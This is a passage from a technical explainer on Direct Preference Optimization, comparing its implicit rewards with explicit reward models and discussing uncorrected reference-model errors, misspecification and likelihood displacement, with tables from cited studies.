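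A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit rewards were systematically backwards. This may be because two of the four rejected answers began with "My", as did both paraphrases that expressed agreement. If training made "My" a less likely opening, it would also have lowered the reward of those paraphrases. The experiment didn't isolate this effect, but if it is the reason, the result is good evidence that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens. The 2% figure would then depend heavily on the phrases chosen, and other paraphrases might score much higher.

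The chosen and rejected training answers never shared an opening, so the first word alone was enough to rank them, which is another case of confounding. The explicit reward models could have used the same shortcut, but what they learned still carried over to the new wording.

### Results on chat and maths

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic comparison with six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which contains general prompts and answers labelled with GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. They trained another set on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect maths solutions. Further maths and coding pairs came from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the average share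 of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
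| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of the UltraFeedback test. However, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of reward, between 6 and 7 percentage points, and translation reduced it more for the explicit models. The chat results therefore don't show that the implicit reward lost more accuracy when the wording changed. Razin and colleagues argue that differences in wording also explain the gap on the original test, since test answers always use somewhat different words from training answers. That is plausible, but these figures alone can't confirm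 it.

Explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On maths pairs from RewardBench, which present the solutions differently, the explicit models reached 98.8%, while the implicit rewards' accuracy was close to chance.

However, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that the correct solution in these pairs always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an explicit reward model fell from above 95% to 73%. A reward could therefore score well or badly on these pairs because of the format rather than the maths. The format may also have affected the unusually good result for implicit rewards trained only on chat.

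When the subject changed, the implicit reward often did as well or better, most clearly on code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, but say that factors besides wording probably affect how well each kind of reward generalises.

They did test two other possible causes of the gap, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first is that an explicit reward model scores only the representation of the finished answer, while the implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished text. The second is that the implicit reward includes a reference model. The gap remained when they gave the explicit model the average representation across the whole answer, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

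A third kind of reward supports their account. They showed a model the question and answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but it doesn't depend directly on the probabilities of the words in the answer. It reached 66.7% on the paraphrased chat pairs, close to the explicit models' 68.7%.

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to rewording. Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt and answers lowered a standard explicit model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt. Other changes, such as typing errors or added quotation marks, usually lowered accuracy more. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the average drop in accuracy across all changes on difficult chat prompts from 16.6 to 8.7 points.

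### Whether DPO must learn to generate as well as verify

A rival explanation is that DPO's reward may be less accurate than an explicit reward model's because DPO involves learning a harder task. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and an explicit reward model only scores answers, while DPO trains a single model to both score and write them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between checking and producing to explain why reinforcement learning often gives better language models than training directly on a fixed dataset. In this account, a simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that would score best under such a reward.

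Razin and colleagues show that this can't be the whole story for the accuracy of the reward. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1 and δ at 1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a correct answer, the tuned model's chance is only about one in 45 million. So the reward can be perfect even though the model almost never produces a correct answer.

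They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, in large networks, generally hard to find. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected answer was an invalid one. After training a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks, they tested it on 200 new ones:

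| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs ranked correctly | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes the model could produce | not applicable | none |

The model clearly learned to check routes without learning to find them. Its implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, but it didn't produce a single valid route in one attempt at each network. This rules out a competent route-finder but not a small improvement, because a random ordering of a network's points has only a 1 in 181,440 chance of tracing a valid cycle if the network has just one.

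This is strong evidence that the rival explanation doesn't account for reward accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers may still help explain why models trained by DPO and RLHF perform differently.

### Other comparisons of the two rewards

An earlier study found a smaller disadvantage for DPO. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on three preference datasets, using two Gemma models and a Mistral model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across the experiments that used other datasets, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at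 most.

Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback but a different model wrote the answers. In another, rewards trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both, so changes other than new wording in the answers can also cause problems.

After training on Chatbot Arena, however, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit reward on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another dataset labelled by GPT-4. Its average on RewardBench was also higher, at 60.1% compared with 56.3%. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit reward had the higher average.

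The two studies disagree about UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues found a gap of over 10 points on new pairs from this dataset, while Lin and colleagues found gaps of 0 to 3 points. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000, and a larger dataset leaves fewer words and phrases unseen. They also tuned each method's settings separately. If the amount of data is the reason, the large gaps that Razin and colleagues found exaggerate the problem for a developer with a big dataset.

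A benchmark that includes factual errors gave the opposite result. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same four preference datasets. DPO's implicit reward was more accurate in every case, by 2 to 5 percentage points. For example, when trained on Chatbot Arena data, it ranked 57.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 52.2% for the explicit model.

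This doesn't necessarily contradict Razin and colleagues. Only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts test factual knowledge in chat, and the rest cover maths, code and safety. Much of this is new subject matter for rewards trained mainly on general conversation, and Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards did comparatively well when the subject changed. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison for the factual prompts alone, so it is unclear which kind of reward is better at detecting false statements.

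They suggest that the reference model gives DPO its advantage. When they scored the same DPO models without it, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points and was lower than that of the explicit models. *RewardBench* similarly reports that using the wrong reference model reduced an implicit reward's accuracy to roughly chance. Accuracy figures for implicit rewards are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator used the reference model from training.

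No one seems to have repeated the paraphrase experiment of Razin and colleagues. The closest work from 2026 is Zhou and Li's *RMGAP*. They wrote four answers to each prompt in different styles, then rewrote the prompt so that only one style suited it. For instance, a request for a definition of armed robbery came either from someone drafting legal documents or from someone preparing a talk for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project picked the suitable answer in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model with the same underlying language model. When choosing among all four answers, they picked the suitable one 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for guessing.

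This result agrees with the earlier finding that DPO's reward is less accurate, but Zhou and Li tested a different ability. They paraphrased the prompts, not the answers, and varied the style while trying to keep the content equally good. They matched the underlying model but don't report matching the training data.

Another 2026 study, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identifies a separate weakness. Training fits only the total implicit reward for a whole answer, but developers sometimes use that reward to score unfinished answers step by step.

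### The graphics-card pair in other words

Suppose a developer runs DPO on the correctly labelled graphics-card pair. The chosen answer is "The RTX 3060 Ti has more raw memory bandwidth", and the rejected answer names the 4060 Ti instead. The table applies the last-layer analysis of Razin and colleagues to four examples to show how the reward of other sentences about the same fact would change. It is an inference, not an experimental result.

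| New sentence | True? | Likely direct effect on its implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It's the RTX 3060 Ti." | Yes | Rises, because it contains "3060" |
| "The older card does." | Yes | Little change, because it names neither card |
| "The RTX 4060 Ti has less raw memory bandwidth." | Yes | Falls, because it contains "4060" |
| "The RTX 3060 Ti has less raw memory bandwidth." | No | Rises, because it contains "3060" |

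In the last two rows, training on a true answer lowers the reward of a true sentence and raises the reward of a false one. The only tokens that differ within the training pair are those in the card's name, so they receive most of the update, and changing "more" to "less" does little to offset their effect. Full training would also change the model's representations, which could reduce or remove the problem. Adding pairs that state the same fact in several ways, including some in which "4060" belongs in the right answer, could also help reduce or remove it.

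An explicit reward model would handle these sentences better if its representations clearly distinguished "more" from "less", but they may not. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an explicit model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false explanation scored 4.66.

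As the earlier odds examples showed, a model won't necessarily output a sentence just because its reward is wrong. If training leaves the reward of "The older card does" near zero, that sentence keeps roughly the probability it had before DPO. The more likely harm is that the model learns a correction in only one wording, so it answers correctly when it starts with "The RTX" but repeats its old mistake when it phrases the answer differently.

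The implicit reward affects outputs more directly in iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers and those with the highest and lowest rewards become the next training pair. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2B and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The first round of DPO raised this win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% when the pairs were chosen using an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% when they were chosen using the implicit reward. The judge assessed how well the answers followed instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the choice of reward affected factual accuracy.

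## Errors of the starting model that DPO leaves in place

Even when every label is correct, DPO can leave a wrong answer more probable than the right one. In the earlier example of a correctly labelled pair, training cut the odds in favour of the wrong card from 8:1 to 2:1. With β at 0.1, this lowers the loss on that pair from 0.693 to 0.626, although the model still gives the wrong answer twice as often as the right one.

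### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how low the loss must go before the right answer becomes the more probable one. Write $c$ for the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected answer, and $m$ for the tuned model's log-odds in favour of the chosen one:

$$c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)},\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}$$

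The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big)$$

Before training, $m=-c$, so the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ however wrong the reference model is. The two answers become equally probable when $m$ reaches zero. Since the loss falls as $m$ rises, the ranking is correct if and only if the loss is at or below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For the graphics cards, $c=\log 8\approx 2.08$. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to about 0.595. Larger errors need a much lower loss:

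| $c$ | Reference model's odds for the wrong answer | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.08 | 8 to 1 | 0.595 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.474 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |

A $c$ of 20 sounds extreme, but long answers can easily reach it, because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

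Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make a ranking virtually impossible to correct. That seems too strong for a short answer and a small β, since 0.595 is not a demanding target, but it fits the lower rows and the right-hand column much better.

Some variants of DPO have a stricter limit on how large an error they can correct. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains the model to shift the log-odds towards the preferred answer by a fixed amount, $1/(2\tau)$, where τ is a setting. If the reference model favours the wrong answer by more than that, the wrong answer stays more likely even when the loss is zero. With τ at 0.1, the shift is 5, which would correct the 8-to-1 pair but not one with a $c$ of 20.

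*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss limits how far training can fall short of the best achievable share of comparisons in which the odds move towards the answer that raters prefer. The shortfall is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}$, where the excess loss is the gap between the actual loss and the lowest possible one. An excess of 0.02, for instance, allows a shortfall of at most 20 percentage points. Like reward accuracy, this guarantee concerns only the direction of change.

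### Rankings before and after DPO

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for over a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 pairs from each. Most of the preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most datasets. The main exception was the Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise dataset.

Two of the models, Tülu 2 and Zephyr, appear both before and after DPO. The "per token" rows use the average probability of an answer's tokens, which removes much of the penalty on long answers.

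| Pairs and measure | Tülu 2 7B, before → after DPO | Zephyr 7B, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, whole answer | 46.7% → 46.1% | 46.2% → 46.5% |
| HH-RLHF, per token | 51.8% → 51.4% | 49.5% → 50.9% |
| Alpaca Farm, whole answer | 41.9% → 42.1% | 41.5% → 42.1% |
| Alpaca Farm, per token | 53.2% → 53.4% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Synthetic GPT-J, whole answer | 77.8% → 77.7% | 78.9% → 79.6% |
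| Synthetic GPT-J, per token | 94.3% → 94.4% | 94.3% → 95.1% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. However, the models may not have trained on these pairs, and an average can stay steady when new errors cancel out corrections.

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, and tracked individual training pairs. They measured progress when validation loss, the loss on pairs held back from training, was lowest. Developers usually stop around then because the model starts to overfit. By that point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that Pythia's reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers in pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun.

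By this measure, the starting model misranks just over half of the HH-RLHF pairs, so correcting fewer than 10% of those errors raises ranking accuracy by at most about five points.

### What a wrong ranking means for a long answer

Many of these "errors" do not involve false beliefs. In the hardest pair that Chen and colleagues print, a user has just said they will check a website's reviews of VPN services. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-odds favour the short reply by 457.6. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the model would rank almost any long paragraph below a two-word reply. With β at 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse the ranking. Reversing it would also be undesirable, because the model would have to make that exact paragraph more likely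 than a brief acknowledgement.

The figures of 60% and 10% therefore reflect both mistaken content and differences in length. Averaging per token reduces the effect of length, but software can't sample from the averaged probabilities, so that measure doesn't describe what a user would see either.

The graphics-card pair, with its two answers of equal length, is more like the pairs that Chen and colleagues call easy to flip, whose $c$ is small and positive. They give three examples, with $c$ between 0.26 and 0.45. After training, the average loss on two of them was 0.16 and 0.19, low enough to correct the ranking at a β of 0.1 or even 1. On the third it was 0.86, above the starting value of 0.693, so training had moved the odds the wrong way. We can't infer from three selected examples how often DPO corrects such pairs, and Chen and colleagues don't report a separate rate for short factual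 answers.

### Better answers without better rankings

A model can improve without correcting many rankings, because it can give answers other than the two in a pair. Chen and colleagues say they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the win rate, using 500 prompts from the training data. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned Pythia model's answer to the reference model's.

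Early in training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still going down. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the two answers further apart eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. In a second experiment, they multiplied $c$ in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. At factors of 1.25 or more, which kept the model closer to the reference model, the two measures moved together.

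This is a good reason not to treat low ranking accuracy as proof that DPO failed. A request such as "suggest some bath toys" has many good answers, and how the model ranks any two of them hardly matters. The ranking matters much more when a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, because the odds between the two largely determine what the user reads. A rising win rate offers little reassurance on such questions, since an AI judge may like an answer for reasons other than its accuracy.

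### Changing the role of the reference model

GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 are small and old, but newer models also start out ranking many pairs wrongly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's training pairs. Even the best version, which had already been preference-tuned, gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. The researchers used whole-answer probabilities, so length probably accounts for some of these errors as well.

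DPO gives a pair less weight as the odds shift towards the right answer, even if the model still favours the wrong one. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1 and the reference model favours the wrong answer by about 20 to 1. By the time training has reduced this to 2.7 to 1, the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

At β = 0.1 the effect is much weaker. For the graphics-card pair, the weight is still 0.45 when the two cards become equally likely. If DPO leaves that error in place, a more likely reason is that the dataset contains too few relevant pairs or training ends too soon.

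Their remedy is to set the reference model's lead to zero whenever that model favours the rejected answer. The loss on the graphics-card pair would then start at 0.80 instead of 0.693, and the pair would keep a weight of at least one half until the model being trained gave the right card the same probability as the wrong one. Where the reference model already favours the chosen answer, the method is identical to DPO. It improved scores on two general instruction-following benchmarks by an average of 41% relative to DPO.

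Other researchers have made different choices:

- *SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model from the loss altogether and trains on the average log-probability per token. This brings the training objective closer to the way the model generates text, but gives up the reference model's stabilising effect.
- *FocalPO* (2025) accepts that DPO is bad at correcting wrong rankings and concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. For someone trying to fix factual errors, that is close to giving up on the pairs that matter most.
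- Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a penalty while the rejected answer is still the more probable one. The penalty lowers the probability of the answer that the reference model produces when it always picks the likeliest next token.

Sun's method would suit the graphics-card question, where the reference model's most likely answer is the wrong card. Compared with DPO, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 41.8% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B. But the answer it penalises could also be a good one, and Sun leaves tests of factual accuracy to future work. These gains and those Yuan and colleagues report are for general helpfulness, so they are weak evidence that either method corrects factual errors.

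### Fresh answers and repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues recommend starting from a stronger reference model or running DPO in several rounds with new answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that several rounds could help because each one can update both the reference model and the source of the answers.

Suppose each round of DPO shifts the odds towards the right graphics card by a factor of 4. The first round takes them from 8 to 1 for the wrong card to 2 to 1. If the tuned model then becomes the new reference model, $c$ is only 0.69, and the loss starts again at 0.693 and needs to fall only to 0.659. A second round makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of the right card. At that rate, a pair with a $c$ of 20 would take 15 rounds.

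Some evidence suggests that this works in general. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate than DPO on a fixed dataset, though a win rate doesn't show whether the model became more accurate. The paper also describes the iterative method as expensive, because developers have to generate and label new answers repeatedly.

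Sampling from the model also has a limit, because all the sampled answers may be wrong. If the model favours the wrong card by 8 to 1, a set of four samples will include both cards about 38% of the time. At 1,000 to 1, this falls to about 0.4%, and nearly all the pairs would compare one wrong answer with another. Correcting the errors the model favours most strongly would therefore require right answers from another source.

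No published study seems to have repeated the count of corrected pairs on a much larger model or on freshly sampled answers, so it is uncertain how often DPO leaves errors in place in current models. The formula for the required loss, however, holds for a model of any size.

### When the model can't fit every preference

The problems described so far arise because training stops short of its goal. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can go wrong even with perfect optimisation, unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

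DPO's derivation assumes that training can set each answer's probability independently, as long as the probabilities sum to 1. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and changing one affects the probabilities of many answers. The model therefore cannot represent some combinations of probabilities, or the implicit rewards that correspond to them.

Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth is not among the estimates it can produce, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The slope of the best line depends on where on the curve most of the data points lie, and no amount of extra data from the same part will fix that.

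Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO in the same geometric terms. Picture a space with one dimension for each possible answer to each prompt, so that a single point represents a complete set of scores. The raters' true scores are one point. The implicit rewards that the model can represent form a surface with fewer dimensions. DPO finds the point $r$ on this surface, $\mathcal R$, that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

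Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the data compares answers $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true share of raters who prefer $i$, $p_{ij}(r)$ is the share that the implicit reward predicts, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between these two shares. If the true scores lie on the surface, DPO finds them regardless of the counts. If they don't, some predictions must be wrong, and the counts determine which ones.

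### How correct labels can favour the wrong card

Their smallest example has three answers and a model with a single adjustable number, θ. In terms of the graphics-card question, let the answers be the right card, the wrong card and an off-topic remark, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters then prefer the right card to the wrong one 73% of the time, and the wrong card to the off-topic remark 73% of the time. The model gives the three answers probabilities in the proportions

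$$e^{-\theta} : e^{\theta} : 1$$

The model starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely. Raising θ makes the wrong card more likely and the right card less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The model cannot make both cards more likely relative to the off-topic remark.

Suppose most of the training pairs compare the wrong card with the off-topic remark. The raters rightly prefer the wrong card, because it at least addresses the question. The model can fit those pairs only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of the right card.

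| Method | Comparisons: right–wrong, right–off-topic, wrong–off-topic | Right card | Wrong card | Off-topic | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |
| AuxDPO | 10, 10, 10 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |

Training with DPO on the unbalanced data makes the model worse than it was before and leads it to rank the two cards in the opposite order to the raters. DPO works well on the balanced data, although the raters' preferences are the same and only the mix of pairs has changed. This also illustrates a warning in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

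RLHF would avoid this failure if its explicit reward model were accurate. That model can give each answer its own score, so it can learn the scores 2, 1 and 0 from either dataset. Reinforcement learning would then lower θ, because a lower θ raises the average score.

### The proposed correction

AuxDPO, the method in the last two rows, adds two adjustable numbers to the loss for each training pair, one per answer. These act as temporary corrections to the implicit rewards. A constraint keeps them from changing the solution that RLHF would reach.

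In the example, the constraint allows AuxDPO to add the same amount to both cards' scores. Adding 1.5 to each accounts for the raters' preference for either card over the off-topic remark. To reproduce the true scores, the model then needs implicit rewards of only 0.5 for the right card and −0.5 for the wrong one, relative to the off-topic remark. Setting θ to −0.5 produces these rewards. The finished model does not use the extra numbers when it generates text.

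Enforcing the constraint exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so AuxDPO applies it approximately to each batch of pairs. Even so, training an 8-billion-parameter model with AuxDPO used about 82 gibibytes of memory on most of the processors, compared with 29 for DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the failure can happen, but they don't show that it is common. Their one-parameter model is much simpler than a language model with billions of parameters, and their analysis is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the tuned model close to the reference model. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), a talk about this work, Gopalan says there is no general way to predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good or a bad outcome.

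Their experiments on real models suggest that the correction is useful. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's general preferences, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some subjects.

| Subject | Before | After DPO | After AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 |
| Engineering | 10.2 | 17.8 | 32.2 |
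| Maths | 11.8 | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| Biology | 55.9 | 52.4 | 75.1 |
| History | 38.1 | 32.6 | 47.4 |
| Law | 27.3 | 23.6 | 34.5 |

DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects with separate results, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. In tests that trained only part of a model, AuxDPO's advantage was clear when very few parameters could change, as expected from the theory. But none of these experiments measured how far the true scores lay from those the model could represent, so AuxDPO's extra numbers may also help for some other reason.

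A larger model should reduce this kind of misspecification, but Wills and colleagues identify another kind that size can't fix. Any method that gives each answer a single score restricts how the preference rates for different pairs can be related. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 99%, no set of scores can match all three rates, even though the comparisons give a consistent order. An explicit reward model that uses Bradley-Terry has the same limitation.

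Gopalan and colleagues also found that DPO can correct many of a model's errors when the preference pairs address them directly. They ran it on MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct option as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 25.4% to 46.6%. The training data didn't include the answers to those questions, so much of the gain probably came from better use of knowledge already in the model, or from learning the test format.

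## How DPO raises the probability of answers nobody rated

Training on a correctly labelled pair can make the right answer less probable. The DPO loss depends on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable, if the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, including some that no rater has seen. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for this drop in the chosen answer's probability.

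### A better loss with a rarer right answer

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to the graphics-card question a probability of 0.30 and the rejected answer 0.20. All other answers share the remaining 0.50. After some training, the right answer is down to 0.15 and the rejected one to 0.01. With β at 0.1, the right answer's lead in implicit reward is

$$0.1\times\left(\log\frac{0.15}{0.30}-\log\frac{0.01}{0.20}\right)=0.1\times\log 10\approx 0.23$$

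The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.23)\approx 0.585$, down from 0.693. Meanwhile, all the other answers together have risen from 0.50 to 0.84.

Very different outcomes give the same loss:

| Outcome | Right answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Right answer triples | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.585 |
| Right answer stays the same | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.585 |
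| Right answer halves | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.585 |

In each of the last three rows, the chosen answer is 15 times as probable as the rejected one. All three would count as successes under reward accuracy and ranking accuracy, so a developer has to track the chosen answer's probability to see how the rows differ.

The harm depends on which other answers become more likely. If they are different wordings of the right answer, the user loses nothing. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when these answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

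### How the chosen answer gets dragged down

Each DPO step pushes the two answers in opposite directions with equal weight, but because they share parameters, pushing the rejected answer down can also lower the chosen one. With $g(y)$ again for the direction that raises the probability of answer $y$ fastest, a small step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g(y_c)\|^2-g(y_c)\cdot g(y_r)$$

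The first term comes from increasing the chosen answer's probability. The second term is large when changes that make one answer more probable also make the other more probable. If the second term exceeds the first, the chosen answer becomes less probable. The rejected answer's probability then falls even faster, so the loss still decreases.

Some overlap of this kind is common. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed both gradients for UltraFeedback test pairs, using an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. In 71.4% of the pairs, $g(y_c)\cdot g(y_r)$ was positive, but the chosen answer's probability falls only when this product is larger than $\|g(y_c)\|^2$.

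The paper also shows how similar the answers in this dataset can be. In one pair, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected answer is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both answers are "Female." An identical pair does no harm under DPO, because the push to raise the answer's probability exactly cancels the push to lower it.

### Training "No" over "Never"

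Razin and colleagues reproduced displacement using prompts that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single randomly selected prompt. The table shows the lowest probability that the preferred answer reached during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Notable answers that gained |
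|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Several forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "Yes", "yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "no", "never", other forms of "sure" |

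In the "Yes over No" rows, the displacement is benign, even where it is almost total, because the other forms differ only in capital letters or a leading space. Displacement becomes catastrophic when the two rated answers mean nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

Displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair with one-token answers, and in models that had skipped SFT. It can therefore happen without the small models, interference between many training pairs, long answers or SFT stage that other researchers had blamed.

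The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. A DPO step moves the prompt's representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This makes any other token whose vector points in that direction more probable, even if nobody rated it.

In an invented example, each token has only two numbers. The first runs from disagreement (negative) to agreement (positive), and the second measures emphasis. "Never" is more negative and more emphatic than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement and less emphasis.

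| Answer | Its two numbers | Probability before | Match with (1, −1) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | 60% | −1 | −0.4 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | 10% | −3 | −2.4 |
| Yes (unrated) | (1, 0) | 30% | +1 | +1.6 |

The last column subtracts the probability-weighted average match, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. "No" has a higher value than "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains most. This calculation leaves out the change in the tokens' own lists, which pushes "No" up and can outweigh the effect shown here.

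### A score for risky pairs

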